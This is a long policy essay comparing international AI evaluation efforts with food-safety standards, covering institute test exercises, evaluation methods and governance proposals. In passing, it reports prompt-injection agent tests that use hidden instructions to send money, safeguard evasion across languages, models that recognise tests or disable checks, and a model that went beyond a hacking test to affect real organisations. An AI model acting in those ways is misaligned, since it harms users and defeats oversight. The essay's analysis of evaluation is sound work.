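On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute spent extra time optimizing its prompt, gave detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 in the US test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's, which both gave only basic instructions. The US score is the better guide to what the model can do, while the UK score may be closer to what a casual user would get. But if a law had restricted models scoring 80 or more, this model would have been restricted based on the US result but not the UK one.

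### Safeguards in ten languages

In early 2025 Singapore led a second exercise, on whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and with attempts to get around the models' safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French and Telugu.

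Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Sometimes a model opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A third model graded the answers and people checked its grades, but the people were not entirely reliable either, since some changed their judgement when they saw the same prompt again.

### The agent tests of 2025

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and use tools such as email to carry it out. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the second, on cybersecurity.

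For the first set, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. Others were benign requests that could still lead an agent to cause harm, such as reading a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

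The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks depending on the language, with an average of 46 percent. The smaller, openly available model passed between 14 and 35 percent, with an average of 23 percent. These pass rates are less alarming than they look, because the institutes counted a harmless task as failed if the agent refused it or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

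The scoring could also make a model look safer than it was. An agent passed if it ignored a hidden malicious instruction, even if it had failed to process the instruction. The Canadian team suspected this had happened in Farsi, where both models resisted hidden instructions better than they did in English. Agents also had more trouble using the tools in Farsi, and the team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

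Automatic grading was a bigger problem than in the earlier exercises. Two other models acted as judges. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

### How far the setup moved the scores

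The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office used the cybersecurity tests to examine directly how much a score depends on the tester's choices. They ran two open models, which the report calls E and F, on two collections of hacking puzzles, giving each model ten attempts at every puzzle and changing one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68 percent of attempts on InterCode and about 11 percent on Cybench. A law that referred only to "hacking ability" would let a tester choose either figure.

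Most other settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, added almost no successes. When the testers took away one of the tools for running commands, the models usually found a way around the loss. The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39 percent between the lowest temperature and the highest, while Model F's hardly moved. (Seah and colleagues attribute the drop to Model F in their closing summary, which contradicts their own detailed results.)

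Some of the puzzles were also faulty. One named a file that did not exist, which caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. Even when a puzzle was sound, a single attempt was a poor guide to whether a model could solve it. Each model had mixed results on about half of the InterCode puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others.

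Most settings had little effect, which is encouraging for harmonization, but this may not last. The models tested were weak, and extra computing time does not help a model that is stuck. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could make a more capable model look worse than it is. A year later, the UK and the US let Kimi K3 use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the standard limit in this exercise.

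### Who ran the tests

The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, searched for a later published exercise and found none. They also examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that every institute that led an exercise also ran the models.

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent tests, translated material into Kiswahili and graded the results, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. Lack of money cannot fully explain this, because there is no record of Canada running one either. The division of labour was still a problem, because Kiswahili was one of the languages in which the automatic judges were least reliable, and the Kenyans best placed to notice this had little control over how the judges worked.

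Poor countries have a similar difficulty at Codex, where they depend on expert committees and on data from drug companies, but they can vote on the standard. Countries outside the Network have no say in its methods, and Kenya is its only African member.

### A new name and a narrower aim

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names that year.

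The American government remained a member but described its reasons for taking part in national terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". JECFA's scientists, by contrast, do not represent their governments. A Chinese developer would have good reason to doubt the Network's neutrality.

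The narrower aim probably helped the members keep working together, because governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree that a test report should state its margin of error. In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

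### The best practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators (organizations other than the developer) that use existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing that CAISI had released for public comment, so the United States kept considerable influence over the method after the UK took over as coordinator.

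An evaluator first has to decide why it is testing, since a test for comparing models may be unsuitable for judging whether one of them is dangerous. It then defines what it wants to measure and considers whether the test measures that (construct validity). The Farsi results, for example, appeared to measure safety but partly measured language ability.

Next the evaluator chooses a benchmark. The Network advises reading the questions where possible and checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard for the models being tested. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to know whether 10 percent is a poor result or an impressive one.

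The next step is the protocol, which covers everything from the wording of prompts to the scoring of answers. Evaluators should score all models by the same rules, but they need not give every model the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator has to find the prompt that works for it.

This search is part of elicitation. A model looks weaker than it is if evaluators put in too little effort, but too much effort on the same questions produces a setup that fits only those questions. To address this, the Network proposes splitting the benchmark into separate parts. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the setup, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

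This works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but benchmarks for the most worrying capabilities tend to be small. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so the final score would be based on 8 to 12 of them. If a model solves five out of ten, its true success rate on similar puzzles could be between roughly 20 and 80 percent. The Network describes its percentages as only a rule of thumb. Even 100 questions leave a wide margin of error. Canada's institute, part of the industry department ISED, gives the example of a score of 83 out of 100 in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The 95 percent confidence interval for that score is 74 to 89 percent, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better.

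Finally, the evaluator runs the test and looks for faults. The Network recommends starting with small trial runs, keeping complete records and reading transcripts of failures and odd results. A model may score high because it found the answers online or disabled the check it was supposed to pass, or score low because the company hosting it set it up badly.

The document leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know. It does not cover:

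- how to interpret results;
- how to build a new evaluation;
- tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them too;
- red-teaming;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search;
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialized work at a professional level;
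- open-world evaluations, a method that is still emerging.

Some of these gaps should be temporary. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Measuring a residue and measuring a model

A laboratory can use a Codex method of analysis to measure the zeranol in a piece of beef, but the method does not specify how much zeranol is safe. The Network's document likewise describes a method without setting a limit. Because it leaves out interpretation, it also does not explain how others might set one.

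The guidance is also looser than a laboratory method. The Network asks evaluators to choose suitable settings and explain them, so two institutes could follow all of its advice and still get different scores. The American and British teams could both have defended their reading-test prompts. They would at least have had to write down the differences, so a government that received both reports could have seen why the scores did not match.

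Food chemists can also test their method on meat to which they have added a known amount of the drug. If they add 2 µg per kilogram and measure 1.9, the method works. AI evaluators can seldom run a similar check, because nobody knows a frontier model's true hacking ability independently of the tests.

An AI model's test score depends partly on elicitation, meaning how the test setup draws out the model's abilities. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organization behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. The standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the higher score is more relevant for judging a danger, because a capable attacker would also adapt the setup to the model. A test of a dangerous capability gives only a lower bound, since a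 better setup might always raise the score. Testing beef for zeranol is different because the amount in the beef limits what even a better laboratory can find.

### Tests that wear out

Unlike food-testing methods, AI tests can stop working once they are published, because developers train models on text from the internet, and the questions and answers may end up in the training data. This contamination can let a model score well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones. To prevent it, ISED recommends keeping a large share of test questions secret, and suggests that members of the Network are well placed to hold them.

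Detailed tests of hacking or weapons knowledge have to stay secret because they could help people cause harm. This secrecy conflicts with the Network's principle that others should be able to repeat an evaluation. Allied institutes can share the tests privately, but a government outside the group would have to take the results on trust, and such a government is also the most likely to dispute them.

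Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. The institutes acknowledged that the arithmetic problems in the Network's first exercise were probably already saturated. Replacing a saturated test keeps getting more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of timing people on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, this would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

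Such tasks might not stay hard for long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates each model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass 32 hours in about a month, possibly before evaluators had finished timing people on such tasks.

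METR concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Evaluators could instead use tasks without a checkable answer, on which models still do worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But somebody has to judge open-ended work, and the Network's tests showed that judges often disagree.

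Finally, a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests it is being tested. During the 2025 agent tests, one response to a request for a fake identity included a note that the task was an exercise and a warning against doing it for real. The Network asks evaluators to report such remarks but warns that a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

A British test in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell why a model behaves well in an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle and internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that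 the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. Repeating the test would not settle this, since both explanations predict a good result.

### From a score to a risk

To assess zeranol, JECFA needed to know how much of it has an effect on the body and how much people would get from eating beef. A capability test provides something like the first kind of information but almost none of the second, which for hacking would include how many attackers have the model, how often they try, and how well their targets defend themselves.

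Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10 percent and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65), and one who tries 50 times has a more than 99 percent chance. But the simulation had no defenders, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt and lock the attacker out. The same score is therefore consistent with a serious risk to a badly run firm and very little risk to a well-run one.

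Some evaluators fill this gap with a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm in the real world. In San Diego, the Network's members discussed whether evaluations should use risk models but did not reach a decision. Their hesitation is understandable, since many benchmarks have nothing to do with danger. But a government that wants to restrict an AI model because of its score needs a risk model. Without one, it is in the same position as the EU in the first hormone case, when the EU had good evidence that hormones can cause cancer but had not assessed the residues in meat.

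A very low score comes closer to being sufficient evidence, by itself, that the risk is low. If a model cannot carry out any part of an attack, even with the best available tools, the risk hardly depends on how many criminals have a copy. This argument weakens as models improve, and at least one company's case for safety already relies heavily on it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much closer to a risk assessment than any benchmark score is. In one part, Anthropic describes ways that misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, could lead to catastrophe. It argues that each is unlikely, citing the models' limited ability to act covertly, the results of alignment tests, and safeguards such as monitoring. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

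METR reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, giving less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

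In November, METR reviewed another part of the report, on the danger that AI will speed up research and development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July. METR had been harsher about the company's previous report, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

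These reviews are a good sign because Anthropic let outsiders examine its reasoning and publish their disagreement. But the company controlled the terms. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. METR had much more access in November, when it also studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

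A foreign government reading the published version would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it. The EU made a similar complaint about the confidential studies of the hormone MGA. JECFA was more open about zeranol. It relied on unpublished company studies, but it described the experiments in enough detail for others to check the arithmetic and object to the choice of monkeys.

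### Toxicology extrapolates too

It would be unfair to hold AI evaluations to a standard that food science does not meet. JECFA based its acceptable intake for zeranol on a short study of 18 monkeys, and the result changed a hundredfold depending on which monkeys it relied on. No lifetime study in people has tested JECFA's figure, but Codex still set limits. By comparison, the results from the three institutes that tested Llama always differed by less than ten points.

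Toxicologists handle this uncertainty by agreeing on cautious conventions, such as relying on the more sensitive animals and applying a safety factor, which was 100 for zeranol. AI evaluators could adopt similar rules. They could rely on the strongest setup that any competent tester has found, as toxicologists relied on the sensitive monkeys. A regulator worried about Astra's abilities would then use the score of 100 percent rather than 70.3. Requiring safeguards well before a model reaches the dangerous level would serve as the safety factor. Anthropic's early warning threshold follows the same logic.

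The safety factor is harder to copy for AI. Zeranol's chemistry hasn't changed since 1987, so its hundredfold safety margin hasn't shrunk. Suppose regulators measured AI ability by METR's task length and required safeguards at a hundredth of the level they considered dangerous. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, new models would cross the whole margin in about two years. By comparison, Codex took eight years to adopt the zeranol limits after JECFA recommended them. A released model can also become more capable when someone builds better tools for it, so its earlier test results may need revision.

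Slow progress so far is a weaker objection. JECFA needed three attempts to reach a firm conclusion on zeranol. The Network is two years old, and in its first exercise three institutes removed most of an unexplained gap within weeks by reading each other's code. More work of this kind should remove many accidental differences between laboratories. It will not determine how large a safety margin governments should demand, because that depends on how much risk they are willing to accept.

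## Proposals for an international AI standards institution, 2023 to 2026

The Network's institutes can agree on how to report a test score, but they have no authority to decide how dangerous a model may be before governments restrict it. Since 2023, researchers, governments and the UN have proposed institutions that might do at least part of this. Most of the proposals concern assessing evidence and setting standards, as JECFA and Codex do for food, and very few deal with disputes.

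*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the options, also separated risk assessment from standard-setting. One body would help experts reach a consensus on the risks, and another would set standards and possibly monitor whether countries followed them.

### Two panels without a Codex

Governments have made the most progress on assessing AI risks, probably because receiving a report doesn't commit them to anything. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. Independent experts write it, and advisers nominated by governments and international organizations comment on the drafts.

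The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members have three-year terms and, like JECFA's scientists, serve as individuals.

| | JECFA | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The FAO and the WHO | The chair picks the writers; governments and international organizations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
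| What do they assess? | One additive or drug at a time | The capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | The opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Who receives the result? | Codex, which decides whether to adopt a standard | Governments, which may use it as they like | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which discusses it |

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the evidence is too general to base a limit on. In July, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported a warning in the panel's preliminary report that safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. A government could accept that warning and still not know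 whether to allow Kimi K3 on its market. JECFA, by contrast, gave a figure for how much zeranol a person can safely eat each day.

Both AI reports are closer to the general cancer reviews that the EU relied on unsuccessfully in the first hormone case than to JECFA's assessments. To do JECFA's job, a panel would have to examine particular models, which would require access to those models and to the developers' own test results.

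JECFA also needs company data, but drug companies have a reason to provide it. When the documents on zeranol were missing, JECFA declined to evaluate the drug, and without an evaluation Codex could not set a limit for exporters to rely on. An AI developer that refuses to cooperate with the UN panel faces no comparable loss.

Nobody has to act on JECFA's advice either, and in 1991 Codex voted down the hormone limits JECFA had recommended. But governments at least had to make a decision about the advice. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion and doesn't adopt standards, so governments can welcome the panel's findings there and do nothing more.

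### Who would write the standards

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, proposed an exchange where existing organizations, such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union, would keep a register of AI standards and look for gaps. The exchange would help regulators find the right standard among the hundreds available, but it would not write missing ones. The report also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

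Kristina Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, argued that government institutes should help write them. They have technical staff, a mandate to work with foreign counterparts, and influence over their national AI industries. She considered three possible groups:

- the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which were ten countries, including the United States, and the EU;
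- the United States and other signatories, together with China;
- all countries that want to take part.

Fort thought these groups could work in parallel, with the institutes keeping their standards consistent. The Network is closest to the first, since most of its members signed the Seoul Declaration.

Her proposal would give SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee, scientific support that it lacks. But standards from a small, closed group would carry little weight in a trade dispute. The institutes could partly solve this by developing a test method and sending it to SC 42 for adoption. That would take longer, and the method might be out of date by the time it was adopted.

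### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) contains the most ambitious of the early proposals, an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. The organization would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and check whether each government met them. To enforce the standards, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs to those countries.

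Trager and colleagues drew on several existing organizations, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose supervision falls short of ICAO's standards. This gives governments that want their airlines to fly to the United States a strong reason to improve their supervision.

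Certifying countries has two attractions for AI. Inspectors would examine a regulator's work, so a developer could keep most of its secrets within its own country. Governments could also keep different laws, as they do under equivalence, as long as each law met the minimum standard.

The import ban is much harder to defend. An aviation authority can easily tell which country's airline is landing. But if a furniture company in an uncertified country uses a local AI model to design a chair, a customs officer cannot tell by looking at the chair, and the chair is no more dangerous because of it. Over a billion people use AI, so most traded goods would soon have some AI in their supply chains. The ban would probably have to cover only AI services and products that contain a model.

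Whether the threat worked would also depend on which countries joined. If the United States and China both stayed out, members carrying out the threat would have to cut themselves off from the countries that make nearly all of the most capable models. The threat works in aviation because airlines need access to the country making it.

### The Call for Control

Governments took up the idea of an institution in September 2026. On the 21st, during the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

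The Call asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

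That institution would have more to do than Codex, which doesn't verify compliance or call emergency meetings. But someone would first have to set the thresholds and then decide whether a model had crossed one, and the Call doesn't assign either task. The institutes' differing scores for Llama suggest that the second task could be contentious.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the Call at its launch, including those of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also signed. Only five of the Network's ten members supported the Call at that point. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that the United States, China, France, the UK, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed, but warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. More than 30 countries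 had signed by mid-October.

### The Paris Declaration

France held its own meeting on 9 November. The resulting text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". Common technical standards and testing tools would support the framework, which would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems.

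The signatories' most concrete promise is to publish their evaluation findings in a standardized format, except for sensitive ones, and to create a public repository. They also recognized that the Network could help make results comparable. If they keep the promise, a government without a testing institute could at least read the results of governments that have one. But the findings it most needs, on hacking and weapons, are the most likely to be withheld as sensitive.

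The declaration commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize. It provides no way to reconcile standards that differ between authorities, and it does not mention a new institution.

Companies signed the declaration alongside governments, which does not happen at Codex. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control. The Call had asked for mandatory testing, but developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing arrangements. With those qualifiers, a company could probably honour the declaration without changing its current practice.

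The signatories also promised to share information about serious incidents, give whistleblowers confidential channels, and explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

The list of signatories kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's page, from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Both pages list the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, but only the Canadian page lists the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

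The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification" to that list, but neither version sets up a verification body.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer appears on either list, so the promised framework does not yet cover DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. The criticism from CeSIA, the French safety group in the headline, is fair because the declaration sets no shared limit on risk. A signatory could test a model, publish an alarming result in the agreed format, and release the model anyway.

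Still, the meeting brought in governments that had been absent from the Call in September, including France, Japan and the UK, which all run institutes in the Network. Canada was the only Network member on the early lists of both documents.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). At the end, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot implement these measures alone, according to AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

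Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wants the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to push for it. The obvious place to negotiate is the next Global Dialogue, which UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'* says will meet in New York in May 2027, about halfway to his deadline.

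Slow progress toward an earlier deadline is a reason for doubt. In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). With a few weeks left, governments had not reached one. A framework for managing risks would be easier to agree on than red lines, because it could leave the limits unspecified.

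The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models. This capacity matters for standards because a country that cannot run a model cannot check anyone else's test of it, and will have as little influence on technical work as the small delegations have at Codex. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July, had never before joined any discussion on AI.

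Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more immediate measures. She agreed that a leading AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She would make this a condition of sale. A buyer can ask for such a term without an international standard, but a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little leverage over a company with hundreds of millions of users. Barbados would be more likely to get the term if many countries demanded it.

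Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. His proposal revives part of the 2023 certification scheme but applies it to companies instead of countries. It would also turn a voluntary declaration into a trade restriction, and governments would have to decide how to treat Google.

### What the United States, China and the EU want

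The American government has opposed giving an international body authority over AI. At the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, the Associated Press reported. In September 2026, President Trump played down the risks of AI, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

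The United States still belongs to the Network, and in February it joined China and 84 other countries in signing the New Delhi AI summit declaration. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but contained no concrete commitments to regulate it, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The US government seems willing to compare methods and sign general statements, as long as no one else can set limits for American companies.

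The United States has also talked to China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. An agreement between the two countries could achieve more than a declaration by 30 others, since they have most of the leading developers. Other countries would have to accept terms that suited Washington and Beijing, just as other beef exporters had to accept the EU giving the United States its own share of the hormone-free quota.

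China favours new international institutions, preferably ones it has helped to design. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for discussion of an international institution under the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Standards are part of this effort. *让人工智能标准成为国际合作"通用语言"* (2026), a commentary in the overseas edition of the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, argued on 1 December that cooperation is moving from discussing technology to discussing how to write rules and make them usable for everyone.

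China supports common rules but has not backed the Call or the Paris Declaration. One likely reason is that the declaration gives a role to the Network, which China does not belong to and has reason to distrust. Western governments would have similar doubts about an organization in Shanghai.

The EU is the most sympathetic of the three to binding rules because it already has them, and an international standard close to the AI Act would spare European companies from following two sets of rules. Von der Leyen signed the Call on the Commission's behalf, but the EU's members have not acted together. Germany and Spain signed the Call at its launch and France did not. Only three EU governments, Finland, France and the Netherlands, were among the first to sign in Paris. At Codex the EU usually speaks for all its members, which made it a strong opponent of the hormone limits even when it lost.

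### A network in place of an institution

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the Call's demands for stronger testing and common standards but doubts its proposal for a new central body. He observes that a few companies control most of the computing power, expertise and access to advanced models, so governments depend on the companies they regulate for evidence. He proposes building expertise in many countries and then connecting it.

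His model is the Internet, which no single organization runs. One body develops the technical standards that let networks work together, regional registries assign numerical addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Security developed similarly. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the Internet in 1988, separate response teams formed in different countries and industries. In 1990 they founded an association, FIRST, to exchange information, but it never became a global security authority.

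For AI, this means that an evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and that researchers in each place look for the problems they are best placed to notice. The Network's own tests support this, since a laboratory in California might easily have missed how unreliable the automatic judges were in Kiswahili. Guterres similarly said in Bridgetown that there is no single model for handling AI risk, and he asked for comparable evaluations and common terms.

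A network of institutes has no procedure for settling disputes between governments that agree on the evidence but disagree about what to do. Suppose the institutes in London and Nairobi both find that a model completes a simulated attack on a computer network in six attempts out of ten. Britain wants to restrict any model that succeeds five or more times, while Kenya would allow up to eight because it values cheap access to AI more highly. Sharing their methods would not resolve the dispute, because neither government thinks the other's test is wrong.

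The Internet seldom faced this problem because a computer that ignores its technical standards generally cannot communicate with other computers, which gives its owner a strong reason to comply. The response teams in FIRST also had a common interest in stopping worms. An AI model, by contrast, still works if it doesn't meet a safety threshold, and it may sell better because its developer spent less on safeguards.

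A central institution could at least vote on thresholds, but the Codex vote on ractopamine gave exporters a residue limit to cite without persuading the EU to lift its ban. Komaitis could therefore reply that an institution would not settle disagreements over thresholds either, and he would mostly be right about food.

Such disagreement is more harmful with AI than with food, however. Europeans can avoid hormone-treated beef even if Americans eat it, but a country that bans a model capable of attacking its banks can still be attacked by someone using it abroad. Britain's threshold of five would give it little protection if the model remained on sale in a country with a threshold of eight.

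That is a good argument for the most modest part of the Call's institution, its power to convene governments when a model crosses a threshold. The institution could start with a threshold for holding a meeting, which is easier to agree on than one for banning a product, and a country that lost the argument would not have to change its law. Komaitis's network would supply the tests. The network would need some central functions anyway, because he wants institutes to be accredited before they handle the most advanced models, and someone has to decide which ones qualify.

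## Applying the food safety tests to an AI restriction

In a hypothetical case, a country worried about automated hacking bans the sale of any AI model that completes at least 20 percent of 300 cyberattack tasks. Its national laboratory tests a foreign model and counts 81 successes, or 27 percent. The exporting country's laboratory runs the same tasks on the model and counts 54, or 18 percent. The exporter says the model should be allowed on sale and accuses the importer of protecting its own AI firms.

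The importing country would have to defend the ban under the TBT Agreement or the services treaty, not the SPS Agreement, and might also invoke the WTO's national security exceptions. But the SPS tests are trade law's most developed tests for restrictions based on science, so they are the natural ones to apply to the ban.

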